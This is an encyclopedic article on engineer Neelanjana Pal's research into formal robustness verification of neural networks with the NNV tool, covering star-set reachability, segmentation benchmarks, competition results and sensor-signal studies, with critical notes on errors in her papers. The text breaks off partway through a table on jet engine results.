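# Neelanjana Pal and the formal verification of neural networks

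## Her career and the verification method she worked with

Neelanjana Pal is an electrical engineer who researches the formal verification of neural networks, which means proving mathematically that a network meets a stated property for every input in a given set. The property she has studied most is robustness. A network is robust if a bounded change to the input leaves the output correct, or at least within an allowed range. She earned her doctorate at Vanderbilt University in Nashville in 2024. Her published studies cover networks that classify images, read sensor signals and recognise sounds, and nearly all the studies rely on a technique called star-based reachability analysis.

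A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image or a series of sensor readings, into a class label or a number. Training adjusts its very large number of weights to fit data. Networks that score well on ordinary test data can still give wrong outputs when someone alters the input by an amount too small for a person to notice. Testing can expose such failures by trying altered inputs one at a time, but even a small image has far too many possible alterations to try them all. Formal verification analyzes the whole set of altered inputs at once, which allows it to give a guarantee covering all of them but also accounts for most of the computation it needs.

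### Education, posts and collaborators

According to her staff page at the Institute for Software Integrated Systems, Neelanjana Pal completed a degree in electrical engineering at Jadavpur University in India in 2015, then spent two years as a project engineer at Rockwell Automation India. In 2019 she joined VeriVITAL, Taylor T. Johnson's laboratory at Vanderbilt for verifying autonomous systems. Johnson's curriculum vitae lists her in the group from summer 2019 to autumn 2023.

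Her doctorate is in electrical and computer engineering. Her dissertation, *Reachability-Based Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, is dated 10 May 2024. The committee members were Johnson, Gabor Karsai, Alan Peters, Forrest Laine and Hoang-Dung Tran. Of the dissertation's six research chapters, three are about verifying networks that process signals over time, two deal with images, and one describes additions to the group's software. Four of the six rework papers she published as first author between 2021 and 2023. The US National Science Foundation, the defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the work.

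From Vanderbilt she went to MathWorks, the company that makes the MATLAB programming environment. Johnson (2024), in *Neural Network Verification for Robustness of Malware Classifiers*, a set of slides for a workshop of IFIP Working Group 10.4 on 30 June 2024, lists her there. The research statement that accompanies Johnson's curriculum vitae, last updated on 21 October 2025, also places her at MathWorks and adds that she had been an intern at the company as a student. (The Institute for Software Integrated Systems page still has her as a doctoral student, which is out of date.)

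Johnson supervised Pal's doctorate and co-authored all six papers listed in her dissertation. He also co-founded VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verification tools, and Pal made several of her additions to the group's software with that competition in mind.

Tran was finishing his own doctorate in the group when Pal arrived. He graduated in 2020 and became an assistant professor at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln. Pal credits him with pivotal help, first as a colleague and then as a mentor. He was the first author and she was the second on two 2021 papers. One verified networks for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel of an image, and the other made star-based analysis faster.

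Diego Manzanas Lopez earned his doctorate in the group in 2022 and stayed at Vanderbilt as a researcher. He and Pal wrote the 2023 study of battery and engine signals with Johnson. *NNV3* (2026), a paper on the third version of the group's software, cites that study. The other person who co-wrote a paper with Pal as first author was Seojin Lee, a Johns Hopkins undergraduate who spent the summer of 2023 in the laboratory and worked on a segmentation benchmark.

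### From a set of inputs to a set of outputs

The software is NNV (Neural Network Verification), an open-source MATLAB tool that Johnson's group introduced in 2020 with Tran as lead author. Pal did not create it, and her dissertation presents its work as an extension of the existing tool. The mathematics described below predates most of her own studies.

Her definition of robustness has two numbers in it. Write f for the network, x for the original input and x′ for a disturbed one. The network is robust at x when

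‖x − x′‖∞ < δ implies ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ < ε.

The double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest change in any single element, so δ limits how much any one pixel or reading can change, and ε limits how much the output can change in response. This is *local* robustness because it covers only inputs near a given one. *Global* robustness requires the same for every input in the network's domain, which is much harder to achieve.

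To prove the local property, NNV computes a reachable set, meaning all the outputs that the network can produce from the given set of inputs. It needs some way of writing down infinite sets of points, and the one that Pal mostly uses is the star set. A star set has a centre c, basis vectors v₁ to vₘ, and a weight α for each basis vector:

Θ = { c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, for all weights α with Cα ≤ d }.

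The matrix C and the vector d define linear constraints on the weights. For example, if the centre is (1, 2), the basis vectors point along the two axes, and each weight is between −0.1 and 0.1, the set is a small square. Adding the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0.1 cuts off one corner.

An older and faster representation, the zonotope, is a star whose only constraints keep each weight between −1 and 1. Adding up absolute values gives its extent in any coordinate, with no optimisation. But cutting a corner off a zonotope generally leaves a shape that is no longer a zonotope, and analysing a neural network involves many such cuts. With a star, each cut adds one row to C, but finding the star's extent requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. The faster analysis in the second 2021 paper with Tran uses quickly computed zonotope bounds as a pre-filter, so that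 the tool solves fewer linear programs.

An ImageStar is the same object with images in place of vectors. Its centre is the original image, each "basis vector" is an image that marks a pattern of change, and the weights have lower and upper limits in addition to the constraints. Letting one pixel brighten by up to 10 units takes one basis image, with a 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere, and a weight between 0 and 10. Letting every pixel of a 28-by-28 greyscale image vary independently takes 784 basis images.

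NNV then passes the set through the network one layer at a time, using each layer's output set as the next layer's input set. Many layers only multiply by a matrix W and add a vector b. For these, the new centre is Wc + b, each new basis vector is Wvᵢ, the constraints don't change, and the result is exact. Convolutions and average pooling work the same way.

The activation functions between those layers cause the difficulty. They are usually ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with 0 and leave positive numbers unchanged. If a neuron's input has the same sign across the whole set, the ReLU is still a simple linear step. If the sign varies, there are two ways to proceed.

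*Exact* analysis splits the star in two when a neuron's input could be either negative or positive. One half covers inputs of at least 0, which pass through unchanged, and the other covers inputs below 0, which become 0. Each such neuron can double the number of stars, so twenty of them could in principle produce about a million. In practice many of the combinations are empty, but this growth still limits the method.

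*Over-approximate* analysis keeps a single star but loses some accuracy. It represents the neuron's output with a new weight, confined to the smallest triangle that contains the bent line of the ReLU over the neuron's input range. The computed set contains the true reachable set and may also contain points that no input produces. NNV's names for the two options are exact-star and approx-star. Pal chose approx-star for the segmentation benchmark because it needs less time and memory, and her audio work also uses over-approximation.

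The last step is to check the computed output set against the specification. When the specification is a set of linear limits on the output, the unsafe region is everything outside those limits, and a linear program can determine whether the output set overlaps it. If there is no overlap, the property holds for every input in the input set.

Pal's dissertation generally defines a network as unsafe whenever its reachable set overlaps the unsafe region. This is correct if the reachable set is exact. If the set is an over-approximation, the overlap may consist entirely of points that no input produces, so the result is only "unknown". However, the dissertation's segmentation chapter does count pixels of unknown robustness separately.

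A computed set is *sound* if it leaves out no possible output, so a proof of safety based on it is valid. Pal's definition of *complete* adds that each point in the set is an actual output of the network. A complete method can always decide whether the property holds, given enough time. Exact star analysis is both sound and complete for ReLU networks, whereas the over-approximate version is only sound.

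Reluplex and its successor Marabou, both of which the dissertation discusses, search for a single unsafe output and report whether one exists. Reachability analysis instead computes the whole range of outputs. The range itself is useful when a network estimates a quantity, such as the charge left in a battery, because an engineer can compare it with the permitted range and see how far the outputs could exceed the limits.

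### A network with two hidden neurons

A small example shows how much the choice of method can matter. A network takes an input x between −1 and 1. Its two hidden neurons both compute ReLU(x), and its output y is the first minus the second, so y is always 0. The network therefore meets a specification that allows y to differ from 0 by at most 0.25.

Interval arithmetic, the crudest method, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds the difference between the two outputs between −1 and 1. It doesn't account for both neurons having the same input x.

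The relaxed star keeps some of that information. Let α₁ be the input, and let α₂ and α₃ stand for the two neurons. The triangle around the ReLU gives α₂ three constraints:

α₂ ≥ 0, α₂ ≥ α₁, α₂ ≤ (α₁ + 1)/2.

The same three apply to α₃, and the output is α₂ − α₃. Both neurons now depend on α₁, but each can still vary independently within the triangle. The triangle is tallest at α₁ = 0, where it runs from 0 to 0.5. The output reaches its extremes there when one neuron is at the top and the other is at the bottom, so the relaxed star gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5. That range is half as wide as the interval answer, but still too wide to prove the limit of 0.25.

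Exact analysis splits the input at 0. The first neuron's split also fixes the sign for the second, so the analysis ends with two stars instead of four. On the negative side, both neurons are 0, so y = 0. On the positive side, both equal x, so y = x − x = 0. The reachable set is therefore the single point 0, and the proof succeeds.

If x lies between −r and r, the relaxed star gives an output between −r/2 and r/2, so it can prove the limit of 0.25 only when r is no more than 0.5. Beyond that the proof fails, although the network behaves just as well as before. So when the share of successful proofs falls as the disturbance grows, some of the fall may come from the method rather than the network. Pal acknowledges the general problem in her dissertation's survey of approximate methods. She describes them as limited to very small perturbations around individual inputs, with an excess that grows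 exponentially as the input set widens.

### Her case for verification

In her dissertation's introduction, Pal argues that critical applications need formal proof that a neural network functions as intended. She gives two reasons. Neural networks are now used in safety-critical systems, including autonomous vehicles, medical diagnosis and infrastructure management, where an error can be fatal, and even well-trained networks are easy to fool with very small changes to their inputs. She cites crashes involving Tesla, Uber and Cruise vehicles, which she describes as fatal, and warns of more unless the networks that drive vehicles become highly precise and reliable.

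The argument is strongest where small disturbances are the danger. Vehicle crashes support it less directly, because a car's perception system can fail on a clean image. If the network misinterprets the original image, a robustness proof shows only that it will misinterpret slightly noisy versions in nearly the same way.

Her second argument is that researchers had concentrated on networks that classify images, leaving a "noticeable gap" in the verification of networks that process time series, meaning data in which the order of the readings matters. Factories use such networks to predict when machines will need maintenance, and others detect anomalies, recognise speech or pick out events in audio recordings. Their inputs are usually noisy even without an attacker, because sensors have measurement errors and conditions vary. This argument seems better grounded than her first, since the disturbance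 in the proof corresponds to something that happens in ordinary use. It also explains the dissertation's emphasis on signals, and on networks that output a number rather than a class.

Her published positions concern the robustness of neural networks, and the talks and posters listed in the dissertation are all about verification. One from September 2023 is on combining neural networks with Petri nets, a graphical formalism for modelling concurrent processes.

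## Verifying image classification and segmentation networks

Pal's work on images begins with the two 2021 papers on which she was second author to Tran.

### Skipping linear programs

Before NNV can process a ReLU neuron, it must determine whether the neuron's input changes sign across the set. Finding the input's exact minimum and maximum means solving two linear programs, so a layer of 1,000 neurons can require 2,000 of them for each star that reaches it.

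Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Piecewise Deep Neural Networks*, enclose each star in a zonotope and check the zonotope's bounds first. Those bounds may be too wide, but they always contain the star's range, so if they exclude zero for a neuron, the star's range does too, and the tool can skip both linear programs.

The small square star from the earlier example has centre (1, 2), weights between −0.1 and 0.1, and the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0.1, which removes one corner. Suppose one neuron computes x₁ − x₂. The zonotope omits this constraint and gives a range of −1.2 to −0.8. The whole range is negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the tool needs no linear program. Suppose a second neuron computes 3.15 − x₁ − x₂. The zonotope gives −0.05 to 0.35, so the input could be negative or positive. A linear program includes the constraint and gives 0.05 to 0.35, so the input is always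 positive and the tool doesn't have to split the star. The filter doesn't reduce accuracy, because the tool still solves the linear programs wherever the quick bounds don't determine the sign.

Tran and colleagues report that their method ran 20 to 1,400 times faster than Reluplex and produced tighter output sets than competing zonotope and abstract-domain methods. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, had reported that exact star analysis without the filter was 19 times faster than Reluplex on a multi-core machine. These two figures don't isolate the effect of the filter, since both compare the whole method with a solver from 2017. The 2021 competition was a harder test because it compared NNV with other tools of the same year.

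### A label for every pixel

According to Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021), nobody had tried to prove the robustness of segmentation networks before *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*. The obvious obstacle is size, because a classifier with 11 classes outputs 11 scores, while a segmentation network with the same classes outputs 11 for every pixel, or 180,224 for a 128-by-128 image, the example in NNV's *Semantic Segmentation* tutorial. Segmentation networks also tend to shrink an image and then enlarge it, so NNV needs rules for the enlarging layers. These are mostly transposed convolutions, which are linear, so NNV can compute their effect on a star set exactly.

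At the last layer, NNV computes which classes could have the highest score at each pixel for some input in the set. A pixel is robust if the correct class is the only candidate, and non-robust if the correct class isn't a candidate. If the correct class is one of several candidates, the pixel counts as unknown, because over-approximate analysis can't determine whether it is robust.

To reduce computation, the paper introduces *relaxed* reachability, in which the user chooses what share of the linear programs to solve. The tool uses quick estimates of the input range for the remaining neurons. The result is still sound because a quick estimate always contains the true range, but the triangle around the ReLU gets bigger. If a neuron's true input range is −0.2 to 1, the triangle is about 0.17 high at its tallest point. With a quick estimate of −0.5 to 1.25, it is about 0.36 high, and the added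 imprecision carries into every later layer. NNV's relaxation setting ranges from 0, the most precise, to 1, the fastest.

A single yes or no is of little use for a whole image of labels, since one bad pixel would fail it. The paper measures robustness in three ways instead:

- The *robustness value* is the percentage of all pixels that are robust.
- The *robustness sensitivity* is the number of non-robust and unknown pixels divided by the number of pixels attacked. It estimates how many output pixels one disturbed input pixel affects.
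- The *robust IoU* adapts intersection-over-union, the usual accuracy score for segmentation. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that have the class in both label images by the number that have it in at least one. The score is the average over the classes.

The robustness value can overstate a network's robustness when most of an image is background. A network could lose a small object completely while most pixels still count as robust. Robust IoU gives each class equal weight, so it drops much more in that case.

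The segmentation data included M2NIST, whose images each contain several handwritten digits. Tran and colleagues found that networks were both accurate and easier to verify if they used average pooling to shrink the image, transposed convolution to enlarge it, and as few ReLU layers as possible. This is probably because a star passes through average pooling exactly but can lose precision at each ReLU layer. Higher proven robustness in such a network may therefore partly reflect a tighter analysis. Relaxation also sped up the analysis of ordinary classifiers when ReLU layers took up most of the time.

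### NNV in the verification competition

Pal and Johnson were the NNV team at VNN-COMP 2021. Each task in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2021 a correct answer usually earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 100, with a small bonus for speed. The organisers then expressed each tool's points on a benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) lists NNV's total as 57.2, ninth among 13 entries, one of which was a simple random search. The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 779.

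NNV entered six benchmarks. The last column shows the number of wrong answers, calculated from NNV's points on each benchmark. The total matches the 12 mismatches in the report.

| Benchmark | Networks | Proofs by NNV | Most proofs by another tool | NNV's score (%) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 29 | 138 | 18.2 | 0 |
| mnistfc | Digit classifiers | 27 | 49 | 24.1 | 1 |
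| eran | Digit classifiers, ReLU and sigmoid | 10 | 60 | 14.9 | 0 |
| verivital | Digit classifiers with pooling | 53 | 53 | 0 | 7 |
| oval21 | Small colour photographs | 16 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| cifar2020 (unscored) | Small colour photographs | 6 | 148 | 0 | 2 |

NNV lost the most points to wrong answers. Pal's laboratory had proposed the verivital benchmark so that the competition would include pooling layers. NNV matched the best tool on it with 53 proofs, but seven answers that were scored as incorrect pushed its points below zero. Without those seven answers, it would have earned about 76% on that benchmark, more than its total for the whole competition.

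Tools didn't have to supply counterexamples in 2021, so Bak and colleagues caution that a tool whose answer differed from the rest may sometimes have been right. NNV is unlikely to have been right on verivital, where it found no violations and five other tools each found seven. Correctly implemented star analysis can't produce a false proof, so the fault was probably in the code or in how it read the networks and properties. NNV's 16 proofs on oval21 deserve some caution for the same reason. At least four are for tasks that the best competing tool couldn't prove.

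NNV was also slow. On the aircraft tasks, which each had a limit of 116 seconds, NNV proved 29 properties and the leading tools proved 138. It ran on ordinary processors, while most of the top tools used graphics processors. It reported no violations on any benchmark, although the leaders each found more than 170. It also skipped three of the eight scored benchmarks, including one on residual networks, which Pal later added support for.

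Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank NNV fifth of 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The NNV team no longer includes Pal. NNV now searches for counterexamples before it attempts a proof. It then typically tries relaxed reachability, the zonotope filter and exact analysis in turn, so the methods of both 2021 papers are still in use.

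### Ten attacks on two classifiers

One chapter of the dissertation applies NNV to images from ten standard *adversarial attacks*, algorithms that alter an image so that a network misclassifies it. Pal tested VGG16, a large classifier for photographs, on a single picture of a bell pepper. She also tested a smaller network for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. Foolbox, a Python library, generated the attacks, and NNV analysed the results in MATLAB on a PC with 8 GB of memory.

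Each input set lies on the straight line between the original image and the attacked one:

input = original + (l + δ) × (attacked − original).

Here l is the share of the attack applied, so l = 0 is the original and l = 100% is the full attack. δ varies between 0 and a maximum of either 0.0000001 or 0.0000002. NNV checks whether the network still assigns the right class for every δ in that range. The table shows the values of l at which the network passed this check. These were essentially the same for both maximums.

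| Attack | VGG16 | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Up to 98% | 100% |
| Basic iterative | Up to 99% | 100% |
| DeepFool | Up to 99% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Below 97% | 100% |
| Jacobian saliency map | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | Not robust | 100% |
| Pointwise | Not robust | 100% |
| Boundary | No attack generated | 100% |
| Single pixel | No attack generated | Fails from 30% to 80% and above 98% |
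| Gaussian blur | Out of memory | About 80% |

These proofs cover almost nothing beyond the individual images. Even if an attack changes a pixel from black to white, a difference of 255 brightness levels, a δ of 0.0000001 moves that pixel by about 1/40,000 of a level. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so each set contains at most one image that such a file could hold. Running the network once at each value of l would have given nearly the same information. Proving the whole path from 0 to 98% would take about 9.8 million sets of this size laid end to end, so "up to 98%" does not mean that NNV proved the whole path.

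Exact analysis could handle a network as large as VGG16 because the input sets were tiny and few neurons change sign within them. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, had already limited their claim about real-world networks to small input sets. The out-of-memory result for Gaussian blur, which changes many pixels at once, is consistent with that limit.

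The row of 100% results for the CIFAR-10 network is odd. An attack is supposed to end with a misclassified image, so if the network still gives the right class at full strength, either the attacks failed or the images lost their effect when they were transferred from Python to MATLAB. Pal interprets the results as evidence of robustness. She finds the single-pixel result surprising, since the network fails at medium strength and recovers at higher strength, and suggests explanations such as the network's non-linearity. A simple geometric explanation would be enough. The region of images that a network assigns to a class can have an irregular shape, so a straight line can leave it, re-enter it and leave again.

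The chapter also wrongly states that a network found robust by approximate analysis is not always truly robust. Approximate star analysis is sound, so its proofs of robustness hold. In the tables, the approximate analysis returned "unknown" wherever exact analysis found a failure, so the two never conflict. Pal presents the experiment mainly as a way of finding weaknesses in the tool and its workflow, and it served that purpose better than it measured the robustness of either network.

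### The segmentation benchmark

Pal later returned to segmentation as first author. In *Benchmark: Formal Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, Pal, Lee and Johnson (2023) put together a set of networks and properties that they hoped future editions of VNN-COMP would use.

The benchmark has eight networks. Three work on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and five on M2NIST, whose 64-by-84 images contain up to three digits that don't overlap. Five of the eight come from the 2021 segmentation paper, and the other three are new. On ordinary images, all eight label more than 96% of pixels correctly, but their average IoU ranges from 0.62 to 0.87. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the task is fairly easy, since the digits are clear and isolated, unlike objects in a street scene.

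The attack selects pixels with a value above 150, on a scale from 0 to 255, and darkens them by up to one level. For each image, a file lists the lowest and highest value of every input pixel and the conditions on the output. The file uses *vnnlib*, the competition's standard format for writing properties.

A 4-by-4 example in the paper shows how the measures work. The image contains a digit 1 made up of three pixels, and the other 13 pixels are background. Two pixels have the value 254 and may drop to 253, while the rest stay fixed. Pal and colleagues suppose that this makes the network label two background pixels as the digit 7:

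- Fourteen of the 16 pixels keep their class, so the robustness value is 14/16 = 0.875.
- Two output pixels change and two input pixels were attacked, so the sensitivity is 2/2 = 1.
- The digit 1 is intact and has an IoU of 1. The background keeps 11 of its 13 pixels, for an IoU of 11/13. The digit 7 appears only in the attacked version, so its IoU is 0. The average is (1 + 11/13 + 0)/3 = 0.6154.

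The network fails both of the example's requirements, a robustness value of at least 0.9 and a robust IoU of at least 0.8. It fails on IoU only because the 7 is counted as a class, since the average over the two classes in the original image would be 0.92. The sensitivity limit is 100 in the paper's text but 0.8 in the sample file, so the network passes under the first and fails under the second.

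Pal and colleagues ran over-approximate analysis on 100 random digit images with the three MNIST networks, varying the maximum number of attacked pixels per image from one to five. The average robustness value never fell below 99.985%, and the average robust IoU stayed above about 0.97. Both declined as that maximum rose, which they interpret as a sign of the networks' vulnerability. The sensitivity stayed between 0.01 and 0.03, with no steady trend.

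That reading seems too strong. A robustness value of 99.985% means that, at 784 pixels per image, only about one pixel in every eight images is not shown to be robust. The plots also appear to count all of these pixels as *unknown*, with no proven failures. If so, the over-approximation could account for the decline, and the networks may have withstood every attack. The attack is also very mild, changing at most five pixels by one brightness level. The paper gives no verification results for the five M2NIST networks, which would have been the harder test.

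VNN-COMP had not adopted the benchmark by 2026. None of the 30 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list for that year involves semantic segmentation. One obstacle may be how the properties are written. In the competition, a vnnlib file describes a violation, and a tool proves the property by showing that no input produces one. The sample file in the 2023 paper describes the desired behaviour instead. It also sets limits on the three robustness measures, which aren't outputs of the network, so every competing tool would need extra code to calculate them. According to Ladner and colleagues, the version of vnnlib in use at the time couldn't express even linear arithmetic constraints. Robust IoU is harder to express because it is an average of ratios.

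Other researchers have tied segmentation proofs more closely to a practical task. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023), from Imperial College London, Boeing and elsewhere, analysed networks that help an autonomous aircraft estimate its position and orientation during landing. They looked for the conditions under which the networks can operate safely, which are more useful to an engineer than the share of unchanged pixels.

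Johnson's group still works on segmentation but has largely moved away from absolute proofs for large networks. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes traditional reachability methods as failing to scale to segmentation networks or giving overly conservative guarantees. It instead uses *conformal prediction*, which runs the network on sampled inputs and derives a bound that holds, at a stated confidence, for at least a stated share of inputs drawn the same way. An attacker could still find one of the rare inputs for which the bound fails.

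The gain in scale is large. The NNV tutorial reports that an M2NIST network was analyzed in 5.4 minutes, with a guarantee for 99.99% of inputs. A 65.9-million-parameter network for street scenes took 210 seconds, with a guarantee for 99%. NNV's star analysis and α,β-CROWN both ran out of memory on the large models.

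## Verifying networks that read sensor signals

A network that estimates a number is almost always slightly off, so an engineer has to decide how large an error is acceptable before verifying it. Pal led two studies of networks that read sensor signals and output numbers. In both, the results depend heavily on the size of the error allowed.

### An autoencoder between a sensor and a controller

Collaborators at the Technical University of Munich supplied the problem and the data for the first study. In their system, a sensor records a signal and sends it to an *autoencoder*, a network trained to reproduce its own input. The first half compresses the signal into fewer numbers, and the second half rebuilds it from them. The compressed version can't hold every detail, so the rebuilt signal tends to lose random disturbances. The rebuilt signal then goes to a controller, which can malfunction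 if its input leaves a certain range.

Pal and Johnson (2022), in *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool*, tried to determine whether a sensor fault could push the rebuilt signal out of that range. They had presented this work in progress at a workshop in August 2021. Each signal has 100 readings, and the autoencoder's five layers have 100, 75, 50, 75 and 100 values. They used 2,057 signals for training and 363 for testing, and added one spike to each test signal at a random time. A spike is a very short, large jump in the readings, often caused by a voltage surge in the device.

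The input set is a star set centred on a signal, which Pal and Johnson call a Signalstar. They say it sometimes splits as it passes through the network, which suggests that the analysis is exact. Exact analysis is practical here if only the spiked reading varies, because the input set is then a line segment. With exact analysis, an output bound outside the limits also reflects a real failure rather than an over-approximation.

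The published results cover one sample signal. With an allowed deviation of 0.0389 from the original signal, the output stayed within the limits at all 100 time steps. With 0.0233, it did so at 95. Pal and Johnson call this share the *percentage robustness* (PR). A score of 100 means the whole signal is safe, but 95 is harder to interpret because PR doesn't distinguish five scattered bad readings, which a controller might tolerate, from five in a row, which it might not.

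Their second measure, the *un-robustness grade*, describes the worst violation. They define it as the largest distance between the original signal and either output bound, divided by the allowed deviation, so a grade above 1 means that the output can leave the allowed range. In the example, the worst point is time step 96, where the lower output bound is 0.6695. Pal and Johnson give the lower limit there as 0.7057, divide the difference by 0.0233 and get 1.5536.

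This doesn't match the definition, because it measures from the edge of the allowed range instead of from the signal. If the lower limit is 0.7057, the signal is 0.7057 + 0.0233 = 0.7290, and the grade should be (0.7290 − 0.6695)/0.0233, or about 2.55. But the output would then be 0.0595 from the signal, so it would also fail with the larger allowed deviation of 0.0389, where Pal and Johnson report that it passes. The numbers are consistent if 0.7057 is the signal itself, mislabeled as the lower limit. The deviation is then 0.0362, which fails at 0.0233 and just passes at 0.0389, and 1.55 is the right grade.

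In her dissertation, Pal repeats the calculation with the same label and adds that the grade is meaningful only when the output leaves the allowed range. But by her definition, lower grades are informative too. On the corrected reading, the sample signal has a grade of about 0.93 at the looser limit, so it passed narrowly.

One signal and two limits are enough to demonstrate the method, but not to determine how large a fault the controller can tolerate, which Pal and Johnson had named as part of the problem. Pal and Johnson believed that nobody had applied reachability analysis to an autoencoder before. In the dissertation, Pal calls the work the first formal verification for any kind of time-series application. That is doubtful, since the 2022 paper cites earlier work on verifying recurrent networks, which process sequences.

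### Signals of any length

In *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023), Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson moved on to predictive maintenance, which uses sensor data to estimate when equipment will need repair or replacement. One of their networks estimates the charge left in a battery, and the other the remaining useful life of a jet engine, in operating cycles.

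The input to each network is a table with one row per feature, such as voltage or temperature, and one column per time step. Earlier studies cut signals into fixed-length windows, and engineers had to experiment to find a suitable length. Pal and colleagues extended NNV to accept signals of any length and justified this with a lemma for each of two layer types.

The first lemma is about fully connected layers, which multiply each column of the table by the same weight matrix and add the same bias. A layer that turns five features into three values needs a 3-by-5 matrix, whether the signal has 30 time steps or 3,000. Like any linear layer, it maps a star set exactly to another star set, whatever the signal's length.

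The second lemma covers one-dimensional convolution, in which a short filter slides along the time axis and combines neighbouring readings. The number of weights depends on the filter, not the length of the signal. A filter that spans three time steps turns 30 steps into 28, or keeps the length at 30 if the layer first adds a zero at each end. The layer's output for a star set can also be computed exactly.

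Both lemmas follow from the linearity of these layers, so their value is mainly practical. However, the experiments don't use the flexibility, because every input signal, for both the battery and the engine, has 30 time steps.

### Four kinds of noise and two scores

Pal and colleagues disturb either one feature or all of them, at either the last time step or all 30. The number of readings that can vary therefore ranges from one to several hundred, and this number largely determines how long the analysis takes.

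| Noise | Varying readings, battery | Varying readings, engine |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, last step | 1 | 1 |
| One feature, all steps | 30 | 30 |
| All features, last step | 5 | 17 |
| All features, all steps | 150 | 510 |

For each signal, NNV computes a range that contains every possible estimate at the last time step. Pal and colleagues compare this range with an allowed range around the true value. They repeat the test for 100 consecutive time steps and calculate two scores. PR is the percentage of steps at which the computed range lies entirely inside the allowed range. The new score, *percentage overlap robustness* (POR), also counts partial overlap. It is the fraction of the computed range's width that lies inside the allowed range, averaged over the 100 steps.

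In their worked example, the fractions at five time steps are 2/2, 3/4, 3/5, 4/6 and 4/4, so POR is 80.33%. They give PR as 60%, but only the first and last ranges are fully contained, so the correct figure is 40%. Pal's dissertation contains the same error.

Pal and colleagues recommend PR for applications that need a conservative measure and POR for those that allow some flexibility. They argue that partial overlap matters and that POR captures the relationship between the two ranges more accurately. Unlike PR, POR can distinguish a near miss from a large one.

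POR compares widths as if every value in the computed range were equally likely, and some of those values may be impossible because the range is an over-approximation, so POR is not the probability that an output is safe. A looser analysis of the same network can produce a wider range and a lower POR. The probabilistic mode in *NNV3* does give a coverage guarantee, but derives it from sampled inputs.

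Very different results can also have the same average. If 90 of 100 ranges lie completely inside the limits and 10 lie completely outside, POR is 90%. POR is also 90% if every range has a tenth of its width outside. PR is 90% in the first case and 0% in the second, so an engineer needs both scores, and preferably the individual ranges as well.

Both percentages summarise 100 local results, because the tests cover only small sets of inputs around 100 signals from one recording. Pal and colleagues describe the percentages as measures of global robustness, although they define a global property as one that must hold for every possible input.

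### The battery

The battery data come from laboratory tests on a lithium-ion cell. The network was trained on a simulated drive at 25 °C and tested at −10 °C. It estimates the cell's charge from voltage, current, temperature, average voltage and average current. The estimate may differ from the true charge by up to 5%.

With noise on a single feature, PR and POR were both 100 at every noise level, up to 10% of the mean. Pal and colleagues attribute this to the noise affecting only one feature. The choice of feature probably mattered too. They randomly picked the third feature, which is temperature if the features are in the order listed. In the sample inputs that Pal plots, temperature lies between about 0.006 and 0.016, while voltage runs from 0.4 to 1. Ten percent of the mean is therefore only about 0.001 for temperature but dozens of times larger for voltage, so perturbing voltage would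 have been a harder test.

The scores fell sharply when all five features were noisy. They were the same whether the noise affected only the last step or all 30 steps, but the run times differed. The table gives average run times.

| Noise (% of mean) | PR (%) | POR (%) | Last step only (seconds) | All steps (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.77 | 36.2 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 73.87 | 0.83 | 59.1 |
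| 5 | 0 | 35.95 | 0.90 | 91.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 17.89 | 1.11 | 163.8 |

Although PR drops from 100 to 0, POR shows a gradual change, roughly halving each time the noise doubles. This would happen if the computed range widened in proportion to the noise while the allowed range stayed the same. If so, the computed range is about 1.35 times as wide as the allowed range at 2.5% noise and 5.6 times as wide at 10%. The two widths would be equal at about 1.85% noise, so PR would have to start falling between 1% and 1.85%. The largest noise level at which the proof still succeeds would be a more useful result than a PR of 0.

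A PR of 0 at 2.5% noise also doesn't prove that the network fails. Because the analysis is over-approximate, these 100 results are only "unknown", a category that the segmentation studies count separately and this one doesn't. With five varying readings, an engineer could run the network on the 32 combinations of their highest and lowest values at each step. Any estimate outside the limits would prove a failure.

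The scores don't change when the noise covers all 30 steps. Pal and colleagues suggest this is because the last step has the most influence on the output, but the network's structure explains it better. Although they call the network convolutional, the diagram in Pal's dissertation shows that its only layers with weights are fully connected. The first lemma implies that such layers process each time step separately, so noise at an earlier step can't affect the last estimate. The network receives information about the past only through the two averages among its inputs.

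The longer analysis therefore took more time without adding information about that estimate. For one feature it took about 21 seconds instead of 0.7, which is 30 times as long, although Pal and colleagues write "almost three times longer". For all features at 10% noise, it took nearly 150 times as long. They ran the tests on an ordinary processor with 16 GB of memory.

### The jet engine

The engine data are simulated NASA records widely used for this problem. Pal and colleagues dropped measurements that varied too little to be useful, leaving 17 features. They tested a randomly chosen engine, number 52, and allowed an error of 10 cycles in either direction. This network does contain convolution layers that combine time steps.

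| Noise (% of mean) | Sensor 2, last step: PR / POR | Sensor 2, all steps: PR / POR | All features, last step: PR / POR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 / 13 | 13 / 13.31 | 13 / 13 |
| 2.5 | 13 / 13 | 12 / 13.13 | 13 / 13 |
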